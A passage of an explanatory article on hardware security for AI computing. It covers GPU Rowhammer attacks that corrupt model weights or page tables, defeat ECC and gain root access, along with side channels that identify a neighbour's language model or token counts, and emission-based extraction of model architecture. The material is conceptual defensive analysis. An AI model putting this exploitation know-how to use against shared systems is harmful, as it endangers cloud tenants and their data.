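NVIDIA has since added some of the missing protections. According to the *CUDA Features Archive*, CUDA 12.4 made most GPU programs position-independent by default, so they can run from any address. NVIDIA says it did this to save memory, but address randomisation also requires position-independent code. CUDA 12.6 added stack canaries, which the compiler inserts only if the developer turns on the option, and only in functions it classifies as high-risk. Existing programs have to be rebuilt with the option on to get them.

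Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert (2025), in *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda*, studied how attackers can reuse existing GPU code and concluded that GPUs "urgently" needed strong protections designed for their architecture. One option is to check each memory access as the program runs. *CuSafe* (2026) presents a tool that does this on ordinary NVIDIA GPUs, with an average slowdown of 13% across 44 programs, some of them language models. Few operators would accept that slowdown on every customer's request, but it is low enough for testing software before release.

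### What a count of flaws can tell

Counting the CVE numbers in security bulletins would be a simple way to compare vendors, or one vendor over time. In June 2026, GCVE listed 326 records that NVIDIA had issued over the previous 180 days, or almost two a day. That figure covers all of NVIDIA's products, many of which have nothing to do with drivers.

Even a count restricted to drivers would be hard to interpret. It would go up if NVIDIA wrote worse code, but also if the company hired more testers, published more source code or paid for more contest entries. The two bugs Quarkslab reported raised NVIDIA's 2025 total because someone examined a part of the driver that had not been examined before.

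CVE counts also depend on how vendors assign numbers. One weakness in the Container Toolkit received two CVE numbers because the first patch was incomplete. Other errors never get one. The release notes for CUDA 13.4 list a use-after-free in one CUDA function and a bug that could crash the operating system's kernel as ordinary fixes, under internal reference numbers. They also list seven compiler errors that NVIDIA found by fuzzing. It is unclear whether an attacker could have used any of them, but the fuzzing shows that NVIDIA was looking for faults in the compiler, which a CVE count would not reflect.

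Knowing who found each flaw and how long it had been in the code would be more useful. If most reports come from the vendor's own testers and concern old code, a rising count probably means the vendor is working through a backlog. It is a worse sign when outsiders repeatedly report flaws in the same recently changed feature, as they did with the Container Toolkit.

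## Memory errors an attacker can cause

NVIDIA could fix the flaws in its driver and container software with updates, though one flaw took two attempts. Rowhammer is harder to fix because the weakness is in the memory chips. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly reads its own data, which changes bits in a neighbouring part of the chip that may hold someone else's data. Page tables don't prevent this because the program only uses addresses in its own memory.

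Researchers have studied Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory since 2014, but first demonstrated it on a separate graphics card in 2025. Until then, it was reasonable to hope that GPU memory was too difficult to attack. Over the following year, researchers found that on at least one workstation card, the damage did not stay within the data that changed, the IOMMU did not protect the rest of the computer, and error correction did not stop the attack.

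### How reading one row changes another

GPUs and ordinary computers both use DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The cells form rows, and the rows form banks. To read any part of a row, the chip activates the whole row and copies it into a buffer. Each activation makes a little charge leak from the neighbouring rows. If a program activates a row often enough, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips.

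Charge leaks from DRAM cells even without an attack, so the memory refreshes every row regularly. In GDDR6, the memory on many workstation cards, this happens at least every 32 milliseconds. An attacker has to reach a minimum number of activations, the Rowhammer threshold, before the next refresh restores the charge. The threshold has fallen as manufacturers have made the cells smaller. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites earlier tests that put it at 139,000 activations for DDR3 memory and about 10,000 for its successor, DDR4.

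Memory makers responded with a defence called Target Row Refresh. The chip keeps track of rows that programs activate unusually often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. But it can track only a few rows at once, so attackers on CPUs learned to activate many decoy rows as well. The decoys fill the tracker, and it misses the row that does the damage. Manufacturers don't publish how their trackers choose rows, so outsiders can only find out how well the defence works by attacking it.

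### The first flips on a GPU

GPU memory looked like a poor target. A read takes about 300 nanoseconds on a GPU, against about 60 on a CPU, and GPU memory often refreshes sooner. Lin and colleagues estimated that directly copying a CPU attack would activate each row fewer than 7,000 times between refreshes, which is below the threshold for errors in most CPU memory. NVIDIA's GPUs also hide which addresses lie in neighbouring rows, even from an administrator.

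Researchers can plug an ordinary CPU memory module into a test rig and control it directly. They could not do this with GDDR6 memory on GPUs, because manufacturers solder it to the card and no open test equipment existed for it.

The University of Toronto team got around the slow reads by using the parallelism that makes GPUs useful for machine learning. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so it can have many memory requests under way together. Sending requests in parallel raised the number of activations about sevenfold. The team used small differences in read times to work out which addresses shared a bank.

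Researchers attacked four memory banks on each of three GPUs, for 30 hours per bank, with error correction turned off. On an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6, they found eight flipped bits, at least one in every bank. They found none on an A100, a server card, or on a laptop's RTX 3080.

Eight flips in five days is far fewer than attacks on CPU memory produce, but an attacker needs only one flip in the right place. Vulnerable cells stay in the same places, so the attacker can take its time finding them in its own memory and use them later against someone else.

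### What one flipped bit does to a model

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. The exponent sets the number's size as a power of two, and the format adds 15 to the exponent before storing it. The number 0.5 is 2⁻¹, so its exponent field holds 14, or 01110 in binary.

If the top exponent bit flips, the field becomes 11110, which is 30. Subtracting 15 gives an exponent of 15, so the weight becomes 2 to the power of 15, or 32,768, which is 65,536 times larger than before. If the last bit of the fraction flips instead, the weight changes from 0.5 to about 0.5005, which would make no noticeable difference.

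Trained weights are mostly small numbers, and any weight between −1 and 1 has a zero in its top exponent bit. Flipping that bit makes almost any weight enormous. The network multiplies the weight by its input and adds the result to many others, which are now too small to affect the sum. Later layers then work with a number that has little to do with the user's picture or text.

Lin and colleagues flipped this bit in five well-known image classifiers. They report on the attack's website that one flip reduced every model's accuracy to below 1%, in one case from 80% to 0.1%.

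The 2025 attack could ruin a model, but it did not let the attacker read anything. The victim and the attacker took turns on the same GPU, and the attacker had to get the victim's weights placed in a memory row with a suitable vulnerable cell. A bit flip at a random position would usually do much less harm. The owner of a classifier that suddenly gets nearly everything wrong would notice, but probably wouldn't suspect the memory.

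### NVIDIA's first advice: turn on ECC

NVIDIA confirmed the problem and recommended using error-correcting code (ECC), which many of its cards support. ECC stores extra bits with the data so that the hardware can detect errors.

A very small code could store every bit four times, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. If one bit of 0000 flips, the memory might hold 0001. That is closer to 0000 than to 1111, so the hardware restores 0000. If two bits flip, the memory might hold 0011, which is equally close to both, so the hardware can detect the error but not correct it. The GPU's code also corrects one flip and detects two, but it adds only about 2 bytes to every 32 bytes of data.

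All eight bit flips on the A6000 were single flips in different rows, so ECC would have corrected them. NVIDIA said in its July 2025 notice that the researchers had shown that "enabling System-Level ECC mitigates the Rowhammer problem" (quoted in The Hacker News, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026). TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that NVIDIA's advice to enable ECC covered workstation and data-centre cards from the Volta generation to Blackwell, far more models than the researchers had tested.

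Turning on ECC, as advised, uses 6.25% of the A6000's memory and can slow machine learning by up to 10%. In later work on GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out cards of this type with ECC off by default. For its most recent study, the team rented three cards from a provider that did not let customers turn ECC on.

ECC also might not be enough for long. Researchers had defeated it on CPU memory in 2019, and again on DDR4 servers in 2025, by causing several flips close together. The Toronto team warned on its website that future attacks might do the same to newer GPUs. NVIDIA's advice worked against the only published attack on GPUs, but that did not show it would protect against Rowhammer in general.

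### From a flipped bit to other users' data

In 2026, three research projects targeted the GPU's page tables, which sit in the same memory as all users' data, instead of the victim's weights. If a bit flips in the address stored in a page table entry, the entry points to a different page, and the GPU allows access to it.

GPUBreach, from the Toronto team, corrupts an entry in the attacker's own page table so that it points to a page holding other page-table entries. The attacker can then edit those entries like ordinary data and point them to any location, which lets the attacker read and write all of the GPU's memory, including other users' data.

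The driver accidentally gave page tables some protection by placing them in regions of their own. The first region is far from users' data, so hammering that data cannot flip bits in the tables. But when that region is full, the driver takes the next one from the same pool as users' pages. Lin and colleagues discovered this by modifying NVIDIA's open-source driver to print the tables' locations. Anyone reviewing the driver with Rowhammer in mind could have asked where it puts page tables, and NVIDIA could answer without reverse engineering.

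The researchers used this access to steal secret keys from cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, while another process was using the library. They also read a language model's weights. Finally, they changed one instruction in the cuBLAS mathematics library after it had been loaded into GPU memory, which cut the accuracy of models from as much as 80% to zero. This change left the weights intact, so checking them against a clean copy would not have revealed it.

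GDDRHammer and GeForge, from two other teams, also corrupt page tables. According to Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, the main difference is that GDDRHammer attacks the last level of the page table, while GeForge attacks the directory one level above, which points to those tables.

Both Schneier and Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* credit GeForge with 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX A6000. Flip rates that the Toronto team later collected from the papers support this attribution. GeForge averaged 2.2 flips per bank on the A6000, so 202 flips would mean about 92 banks. GDDRHammer averaged 94.8, so 202 flips would mean slightly more than two banks, which makes no sense as a campaign. GPUHammer did not test an RTX 3060.

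### When the IOMMU is on

An attacker who controls the GPU's memory does not automatically control the computer. Page-table entries can also point to main memory, but the IOMMU limits which parts of it the GPU may reach. GDDRHammer and GeForge obtained root access (full administrative rights) only with the IOMMU off. Tom's Hardware reverses this condition when it writes that GeForge works "even when" the IOMMU is disabled. Turning the IOMMU on blocks this route to root access but does not protect the GPU's own memory.

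Many machines run without this protection. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, commonly leaves the IOMMU off by default.

GPUBreach gained root access with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to some areas of main memory, because the driver and the GPU use them to exchange messages. The attacker, now in control of the GPU, wrote false values into those areas, and the driver used them without checking them properly. This made the driver read and write outside its own buffers in kernel memory, and the attacker used these errors to give their program root access.

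The IOMMU worked correctly in this attack, since the GPU wrote only where it was allowed to. The last step depended on ordinary programming errors of a kind reviewers have long looked for in drivers. NVIDIA could fix those errors with an update, but the card's memory would remain vulnerable. The researchers reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. Google paid the researchers a $600 bounty.

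| Attack | Flips per gigabyte, RTX A6000, ECC off | What the flips changed | Root access shown | ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer, 2025 | 16 | Model weights | Not attempted | Stops it |
| GeForge, 2026 | 18 | Page directories | With the IOMMU off | Stops it |
| GPUBreach, 2026 | 45 | Page tables | With the IOMMU on | Stops it |
| GDDRHammer, 2026 | 758 | Page tables | With the IOMMU off | Stops it |
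| GPUThor, 2026 | 114,488 | Page tables | With the IOMMU on | Does not reliably stop it |

### Why GPUThor causes so many more flips

After GPUBreach, NVIDIA's customers could still rely on ECC, provided bit flips were so rare that two or three would almost never fall within the same few bytes. GPUThor, which the Toronto team published in August 2026, tested this assumption.

Earlier attacks on GPUs activated each decoy row as often as the row that did the damage, so they spent most of the time between refreshes on decoys. Attacks on CPUs had switched to uneven activation patterns years before. Copying these patterns directly to a GPU fails because the GPU's memory controller merges repeated requests for the same row into one activation. NVIDIA documents some merging elsewhere in the memory system but not this behaviour. Lin and colleagues worked out when the merging happens and how to avoid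 it. They also inferred that Target Row Refresh acts much less often than earlier studies had assumed, which left long gaps for hammering.

The researchers tested four Ampere workstation cards with ECC off, attacking four memory banks on each card for a day per bank. For comparison, they repeated the 2025 method on the same cards.

| Card | Flips with the 2025 method | Flips with GPUThor | GPUThor, per gigabyte |
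|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 |

The last column is an estimate, because four banks hold only half a gigabyte on the A6000 and a quarter of a gigabyte on the other cards. The A5000's estimated rate is not far below the 550,000 flips per gigabyte of Blacksmith, a leading attack on DDR4. On the A6000, a complete attack ending in root access took almost 22 hours with the 2025 method and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor.

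The older method also found about 30 times as many flips on the A5000 as on the A6000. If the first study had used an A5000, GPU Rowhammer would have looked much more serious from the start. The researchers could not have predicted the difference in flips from the Rowhammer threshold. The A5000 had the highest threshold of the four cards, which should make it the hardest to attack, yet it had by far the most flips.

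### Three flips that look like one

In the tests without ECC, so many bits flipped that some flips fell close together. The researchers found 387 places where two bits had flipped within 16 bytes, and two where three had. They believe each part of NVIDIA's error-correcting code protects 16 bytes, though NVIDIA has not published the details.

In the small code that stores a bit four times, an attacker who flips three bits could turn 0000 into 0111, which is one bit away from 1111. The hardware therefore changes the remaining 0 to 1, adding a fourth error. It returns 1111 and counts a successful correction, although the original value was 0.

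The same thing happened on a real A6000 with ECC on. When the researchers flipped three bits together, the GPU recorded a correctable error and flipped a fourth. The program kept running with the wrong data. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and it is more useful to an attacker than a crash.

The first version of the study, which The Hacker News reported in August, covered one memory bank with ECC on. A day of hammering produced 11 errors that the GPU detected but could not correct, plus one silent corruption. A later version covers four banks and reports 94 uncorrectable errors but still only one silent corruption. The researchers tested only about 1% of the card's memory, so there may well be other places where three bits can flip together, but an attacker might have to search for a long time to find one.

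### Root access with ECC on

With ECC on, GPUThor gained root access only on the A6000, according to the paper and The Hacker News. The other three cards were in the cloud, where the researchers could not turn ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* instead reports root access on all four cards with ECC on. This may be a confusion with the tests with ECC off, where the researchers did get root access on all four. The article also gives the 387 double flips as a result with ECC on, but they came from the tests with it off.

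On the A6000, the researchers used the silent corruption to alter a page table. Because nothing crashed, they could then use the same method as GPUBreach to gain root access, even with the IOMMU on.

The researchers also found a way to use errors that ECC had detected. When two bits flip, the GPU should stop every program before anyone can use the damaged data. But programs kept running for about 10 milliseconds after the GPU detected the error, and a corrupted page-table entry worked during that time. The researchers gained root access in less than a millisecond with the IOMMU off, but didn't achieve this with it on. Of the 94 uncorrectable errors, 26 were in positions that suited the attack.

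ECC detected the two flips as designed, but programs could still use the damaged data during the 10-millisecond delay that followed. A test that measured how long the data stayed usable would have found this problem, which a test that only checked whether the GPU reports double errors would have missed.

ECC still made the attack much harder. The researchers needed about four days to find suitable errors on the A6000 with ECC on, but less than a minute to find a usable flip without it. They also assumed that the attacker had sole use of the machine's GPU. An attacker with brief access to a shared card would probably find the attack difficult, but untrusted software on someone's own workstation might have days to carry it out.

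An attacker who only wants to cause damage has an easier task. An uncorrectable error stops every program on these cards, and the GPU needs a reset before anyone can use it again. The researchers estimate that about one error an hour, with about 20 minutes for each recovery, would put a cloud server out of service for 5.5 hours a day. In their tests, the card reported itself as defective within 18 hours, which could qualify it for replacement under NVIDIA's warranty rules.

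### The advice of August 2026

NVIDIA learned of GPUThor on 29 April 2026 and issued a new notice in August (on the 21st, according to The Next Web). It now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, watching for unusual numbers of memory errors, and restricting untrusted programs. OSG (2026), a research computing consortium, passed the notice on to its sites and noted that the attack has no CVE number. An administrator who only checks for new CVEs would therefore miss it.

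Using both protections makes sense because ECC corrects nearly all the bit flips, and the IOMMU blocks the route to root that starts from a detected error. The attack that used silent corruption on the A6000 got past both. But its last step reused GPUBreach's attack on the driver, so better checks in the driver should stop that route to the rest of the machine.

Monitoring also has limits. A sudden rise in corrected errors is a good warning sign, since memory in normal use should produce few of them. But Lin and colleagues found that NVIDIA's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stops rising. The counter also records a silent corruption as a successful correction. Ordinary users can read it, so an attacker can use it to tell when a bit has flipped.

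The researchers go further than NVIDIA and advise against sharing a GPU between customers who don't trust one another. Avoiding sharing protects customers from each other but not from untrusted software on their own machines. A lasting fix would require different memory, with either a code that corrects several bit flips or a defence that counts the activations of every row. Owners can't add either to an existing card.

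The team will present GPUThor at a conference in The Hague that opens on 15 November 2026, and plans to release the code that day. Until then, few outsiders can check how the attack behaves on other cards.

### HBM, GDDR7 and the server cards

The published tests, as far as they go, show these attacks working only on workstation cards, while companies train and run the largest models on server cards with HBM. The Toronto team has not flipped a bit on an A100 or an A30, both of which use HBM. GPUThor also failed on cards with GDDR6X, a faster relative of GDDR6, and on newer cards with GDDR6, such as the L4 and L40. Root (2026), in *GPUThor*, an article for the security firm Kaspersky, calls the attack only "partially effective".

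Lin and colleagues acknowledge two possible explanations for these failures. The memory may resist Rowhammer, or its built-in defence may work differently and require a different pattern. The team developed its patterns on GDDR6 from one generation of cards and tried them on a gigabyte of memory in each of the others. Even the A6000 would have looked nearly safe to anyone using only the 2025 method.

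HBM is also vulnerable in principle. Other researchers have flipped bits in HBM2 after about 20,000 activations, using test rigs that control the chips directly. That threshold is higher than that of the vulnerable workstation cards but within the same range. Lin and colleagues knew of no such study for HBM2e or HBM3, the versions in the A100 and H100, when they published GPUHammer, because no open test equipment existed for them.

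There is even less public evidence on GDDR7. The Next Web reports that the researchers found no flips on it, but their paper lists no GDDR7 card among those tested. On the GPUHammer website, Lin and colleagues answer "Currently, no" when asked whether the H100 and the RTX 5090, which has GDDR7, are affected. They had not tested either one, but reasoned that the error correction inside both products' memory chips would probably hide single flips. Researchers have since caused flips in DDR5 memory with the same kind of protection.

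The Next Web also repeats a report that GPUThor's route to root could work on the A100. The paper's argument is narrower. The A100 can limit the damage from a detected error to the program that caused it, so crashing the whole card would be harder. But its ECC has the same limit of one corrected and two detected flips, so three flips together could still go undetected. An attacker would first have to flip bits on an A100, which the team has not managed to do.

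The workstation cards are worth protecting regardless, because cloud companies rent them out. The Toronto researchers easily rented three of the four models they successfully attacked. NVIDIA and its memory suppliers could run the missing tests on the server cards' HBM3 with their own equipment. A customer who rents an H100 today can't tell from the published research whether its memory resists Rowhammer or nobody has yet found the right attack pattern.

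## What timing and power reveal to others on the same hardware

In a side-channel attack, the attacker runs only their own programs on their own memory, and measures how long the programs take or how much power the chip draws. If these measurements depend on what another user is doing on the same hardware, the attacker learns something about that user's work. The attacker does this without changing the other user's data (as a Rowhammer attack would), copying it from leftover memory, or reading a forbidden address.

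Suppose two customers share a chip, and one of them, the attacker, keeps timing the same read from their own memory. (The numbers here are invented.) The read normally takes 100 nanoseconds, but 130 when the neighbour starts a GPU program. In one second, the attacker counts 2,400 slow reads, in groups of 60 with a pause after each group. They know from public copies that model A starts 40 GPU programs for each token and model B starts 60. They need the grouping to tell the models apart, because 60 tokens from A and 40 from B would both cause 2,400 slow reads. Groups of 60 mean the neighbour is running model B and has produced 40 tokens, but the timings don't reveal any words of the reply.

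Real measurements are noisy, so researchers usually record many runs of each candidate program and train a classifier to tell the programs apart. Many also build a covert channel, in which two programs cooperate to send data through the shared hardware. A fast covert channel shows that data can pass between two supposedly separate users, but not that a spy could learn much from a victim who isn't cooperating.

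### Address translations and caches

NVIDIA lists the cache banks and memory controllers among the parts that MIG divides between partitions. In *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) accepted that list, looked for a part missing from it, and chose the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small cache of recent page-table lookups.

NVIDIA publishes no details of its TLBs, so the researchers changed entries in a page table while old copies remained in the TLB. If the GPU then used the new entry, something had pushed the old copy out. Repeating this test showed how large each TLB was and which programs shared it. All MIG partitions shared the last-level TLB.

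On a commercial cloud that rented out MIG partitions, the researchers sent data from one partition to another at up to 31 kilobits per second, with about 99.8% accuracy. Sending a 256-bit encryption key at that speed would take less than a hundredth of a second, but sending the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, would take about six weeks. To steal data this way, an attacker would need to run their own program inside the victim's partition. Without such a program, the researchers learned much less. In a preliminary test, they identified which of six machine learning frameworks a neighbour was using, with 100% accuracy.

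The researchers reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022. NVIDIA opened a ticket, but the researchers had heard nothing more when they wrote their paper.

*Behind Bars*, a paper by Gu, Levine and colleagues for a 2026 security conference, describes an attack on the cache of an H100, which has the second generation of MIG. The cache was on NVIDIA's list, and as NVIDIA described, no partition could push another's data out of it, which is how most cache attacks work. But memory barriers, which keep memory operations in the right order, affected all partitions. Starting a GPU program triggers a barrier, which slows one type of read in the other partitions.

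Language models start GPU programs in characteristic patterns, which researchers used to identify the model another user was running on the same hardware. They could also tell when the model finished processing the prompt and began its reply. They estimated the number of tokens in the prompt and reply from the length of each phase. These counts can be a clue to the kind of task.

NVIDIA says in its documentation that its confidential computing mitigates cache side channels, and it lists MIG as a supported configuration. The researchers could not test confidential computing with MIG because NVIDIA had not yet released the driver. They also warned AMD, whose MI300X has a similar partitioning feature, but they had no AMD GPU to test the attack on.

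Dividing more of the memory would not close every channel. *Veiled Pathways* (2024) describes a channel between MIG partitions that uses changes in the memory's frequency. Virtual GPUs also leak information. In 2026, Jin, Guo and Zhang used a TLB attack between virtual machines in a cloud setting to reveal hidden opponents in the game Counter-Strike 2 and identify websites that virtual desktop users were visiting. They did not target machine learning, but an attacker who can identify websites this way might well be able to identify models too.

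### Moving pages on Grace Hopper

NVIDIA's GH200 combines a CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module. When the GPU has read a region of main memory 256 times, the driver moves the page in use into GPU memory. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) found that all MIG partitions share the driver and the 256 hardware counters that trigger these moves. The paper's spy program repeatedly triggers moves of its own pages and times them. The moves take longer when a neighbour is also keeping the driver busy.

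The researchers recorded 20 small language models 100 times each from a different MIG partition. Their best classifier identified the right model about 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. A classifier trained on recordings from one cloud was 72% accurate on recordings from another cloud with a different driver version. For one model, Gemma 3 1B, the researchers also estimated the total number of tokens in the prompt and reply. Their average error was 4.6 tokens across 20 prompts, with totals ranging from 23 to 146.

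These tests were easier than spying on a busy commercial service. The second classifier relied on the burst of activity when a model loads, and the token estimate relied on the moment when a process shuts down after a single prompt. A commercial server normally keeps its model loaded and handles many prompts in a batch, which would probably hide both signals. But the same method also works on victims that don't use the GPU, and it told 25 CPU test programs apart with up to 89% accuracy.

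### Links between GPUs

The amount and timing of traffic between GPUs depend on the program they are running. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) observed this traffic in two ways. They timed their own data transfers over an NVLink connection shared with the victim, and these transfers slowed down when the victim was using the link. They also read NVIDIA's performance counters, which developers use to tune their programs. Some counters add up all traffic on a link, including other users'.

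The researchers tested P100 GPUs in a local server and V100s in Google's cloud. Within one machine, they identified which of 18 applications a victim was running, with an F1 score of 97.78%. (F1 combines missed and false identifications, and 100% is perfect.) In a second test, where the victim used the 3D program Blender on several GPUs, they identified which of 50 characters Blender was drawing, with an F1 score of 91.56%.

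The leak also occurred between virtual machines in Google's cloud. The two virtual machines had separate GPUs and exchanged no data, but an unused link still physically connected the GPUs. The spy could not slow the victim's traffic from there, so it used only the counters, and the score for Blender characters was still over 88%. NVIDIA had already released a driver update that lets administrators restrict the counters, but cloud customers choose the driver in their own virtual machine. An attacker can therefore install an older driver and read the counters whether or not the victim has updated.

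Zhang, Marquez and colleagues left newer versions of NVLink, including the one on the A100, for future work, so their results don't show whether the links in current AI servers leak in the same way. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* noted in 2024 that the security of large language models on several GPUs was still largely unexplored. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) described an earlier attack between GPUs that used their caches, and suggested MIG as a defence on newer chips. Later that year, Zhang, Allen and colleagues reported the TLB flaw in MIG to NVIDIA.

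### Power gating in Intel's matrix unit

Some processors have a small accelerator inside each CPU core. Intel's version, called AMX, multiplies matrices on its Xeon server chips. To save power, the chip switches off parts of AMX when a program hasn't used it for a while, and switching them back on takes time. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025), from North Carolina State University, measured five distinct delays for the same multiplication, from 50 processor cycles when AMX was fully on to 20,000 when it had been idle longest. Intel had not documented these power-saving stages.

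An attacker on the same core times one multiplication on AMX, Intel's matrix-multiplication unit. If it is fast, another program has used AMX recently. This can reveal whether a model exited early, meaning it skipped its remaining layers because its confidence partway through was high enough. Confidence tends to be higher on training examples, so an early exit suggests that the input was in the training data.

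The researchers tested this on a 24-layer transformer that could stop after the twelfth layer. They correctly judged whether an input had been in the training data 81% of the time, recognising 78% of the training examples and wrongly flagging 16% of the others. In a small image classifier, they detected early exits with 99.72% accuracy, although both routes through the model took about the same time and response time alone would not have revealed the difference.

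The researchers also tested a model that sends each input to one of two sub-networks, called "experts". They always identified which expert was used when one had at least eight more layers than the other. With a difference of two layers, accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing. If a model's experts were all the same size, there would probably be little difference for this attack to measure. The researchers trained the model on only 784 sentences, so the results are weak evidence about large commercial models.

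### Emissions from edge chips

A chip's electromagnetic emissions change with the work it is doing, and an attacker can record them with a probe close to the chip. *TPUXtract* (2024) applied this to Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for devices such as cameras that is distinct from the TPUs in Google's data centres. By comparing the emissions with templates built during the attack, it recovered the hyperparameters, or settings that define each layer of a neural network, with 99.91% accuracy. *TPUXtract* covers several common layer types and includes tests on image classifiers such as ResNet-50.

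NC State's *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models* overstates this result by describing it as recreating a stolen model with 99.91% accuracy. The layer settings describe the model's design, which saves a thief the work of designing a good model, but the thief would still need to train it to obtain working weights. The researchers told Google about the attack.

Emissions can reveal more than a model's architecture. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues attacked the same chip to recover a model's inputs, which in such devices may be faces or medical images. *BarraCUDA* (2023) shows that weights can leak from edge GPUs. Both attacks assume physical access, which is realistic for a camera or a drone but much less so for a server in a guarded building.

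### What the attackers did not get

| Study | Chip | Attacker's position | Recovered | Not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Allen and colleagues | NVIDIA GPUs with first-generation MIG | Another partition | Framework in use | Model, prompts, weights |
| Gu, Levine and colleagues | H100 | Another partition | Which language model, token counts | Text, weights |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | GH200 | Another partition | Which of 20 models, token counts | Text, weights |
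| Zhang, Marquez and colleagues | P100, V100 | Another GPU or virtual machine | Application, character drawn | The data sent over the link |
| Kalyanapu and colleagues | Xeon with AMX | Same CPU core | Training membership, early exit, choice of expert | Weights |
| TPUXtract | Edge TPU | Beside the device | Layer settings | Weights |

None of these attacks on server chips recovered the weights of a large model. Timing mostly reveals how much work a chip is doing and when, and multiplying two matrices generally takes the same time whatever numbers they contain. One exception is Thor, another attack on AMX that Kalyanapu and colleagues cite, which reveals how many of the numbers are zero. Kalyanapu and colleagues combined AMX's delays with Spectre, a well-known CPU flaw, to read a server's memory over a network. That attack needed suitable code on the server and recovered one bit every 15 seconds,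 which is far too slow to steal a model but fast enough to steal a short key.

### Why fixes are scarce and expensive

Side channels are usually harder to fix than a missing check in a driver, which a programmer can add with little slowdown. The shared part is usually working as designed, and sharing it or switching it off saves money or power. Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose giving each MIG partition its own counters, which would need new hardware. They also propose separate drivers, which NVIDIA's virtual GPUs provide, but not on Arm processors like the GH200's. Even with virtual GPUs, the leak might move to the software that manages them. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite a later study, MIGraine, that found leaks between MIG partitions even when each was a separate virtual GPU.

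Kalyanapu and colleagues measured what several defences would cost on AMX:

- Keeping AMX fully on hides the delays but uses up to 12% more power.
- Keeping it in its slowest state needs no extra power but makes programs 35% slower.
- Resetting it whenever the core switches to another program costs less than 2% in power and speed at fewer than ten switches per second. At 1,000 switches per second, it costs about 12% in power and 30% in speed.

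The GATEBLEED paper describes the reset as the most practical choice. A program could instead do the same work whatever its input, but a model that normally uses two of its 16 experts would then have to run all of them and could take up to eight times as long. Making the clock less precise would work only if it became 20,000 times coarser. Monitoring is not a good substitute, since three existing attack detectors recognised the GATEBLEED attack at most 10% of the time, even after retraining.

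Intel confirmed the problem. In June 2024, the server maker Lenovo released a firmware update that dealt with the longest delays but left the shorter ones.

### Whether a side channel counts as a flaw

NVIDIA acknowledged Nazaraliyev and colleagues' findings on the GH200 but told them it did not consider the findings a security issue. It called the leakage coarse-grained and said that customers who don't trust one another don't share NVLink. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't need shared NVLink. They also describe a way to estimate, to within 5%, how often a victim reads a piece of memory, which would be much less coarse.

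NVIDIA's position is reasonable for many customers. A company that runs a public model loses little if another tenant learns which model it is, and the company might not accept higher power bills to hide it. But NVIDIA also advertises MIG as strong isolation enforced by hardware, and a buyer could easily take that to include side channels. One reply doesn't establish NVIDIA's policy for every product, or the policies of other vendors. Intel, for example, accepted GATEBLEED as a real problem.

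A buyer who needs protection from side channels should therefore ask for it in the contract, along with a list of the parts that partitions still share. Without that, it is safer not to share the hardware. Renting a whole GPU avoids the leaks between MIG partitions, but the V100 results show that customers with separate GPUs may still share a link. Renting the whole server removes that risk and keeps other customers off its CPU cores. This can be expensive, because a customer who needs a seventh of one GPU may have to pay for eight. The server's operator could still observe the timing of traffic on the encrypted link between CPU and GPU, and anyone who can observe the network could still time the replies.

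## Firmware, secure start-up and confidential computing

Renting a whole server keeps other customers off the hardware, but the server's operator can still read and change the GPU's registers and memory over PCIe. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The customer no longer has to trust the operator, but depends more on NVIDIA's firmware, because that firmware now helps keep the operator out.

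NVIDIA introduced GPU confidential computing with the Hopper generation. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) described the feature in July 2023, when it was still in early access. Gu and colleagues used NVIDIA's patents and their own recordings of the driver's traffic to work out how the feature's parts fit together and whether data stays protected as it moves between them. They tested driver versions 550 and 570 on a server with AMD processors.

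### Keeping the operator out

Researchers proposed confidential GPUs before NVIDIA sold one. Graviton, a 2018 design, required changes to the GPU's command processor. Its designers couldn't alter NVIDIA's chips, so they tested it by emulation. HIX, from 2019, changed the connection between CPU and GPU instead, but did not protect against hardware attacks on that connection or on the GPU's memory. Because NVIDIA designs its own GPUs, it could build the protection into the chip.

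NVIDIA's version of confidential computing needs a CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, which run the customer's software in a protected virtual machine. The CPU encrypts that machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor doesn't have. The operator then passes a GPU through to the virtual machine. Most of the GPU's memory becomes a protected region, where data is unencrypted but the hardware blocks the host from reading it.

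The design treats the PCIe connection between the CPU and GPU as untrusted. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, and the CPU can't read the GPU's protected region, so they exchange data through a staging buffer in ordinary main memory. NVIDIA also calls this a bounce buffer.

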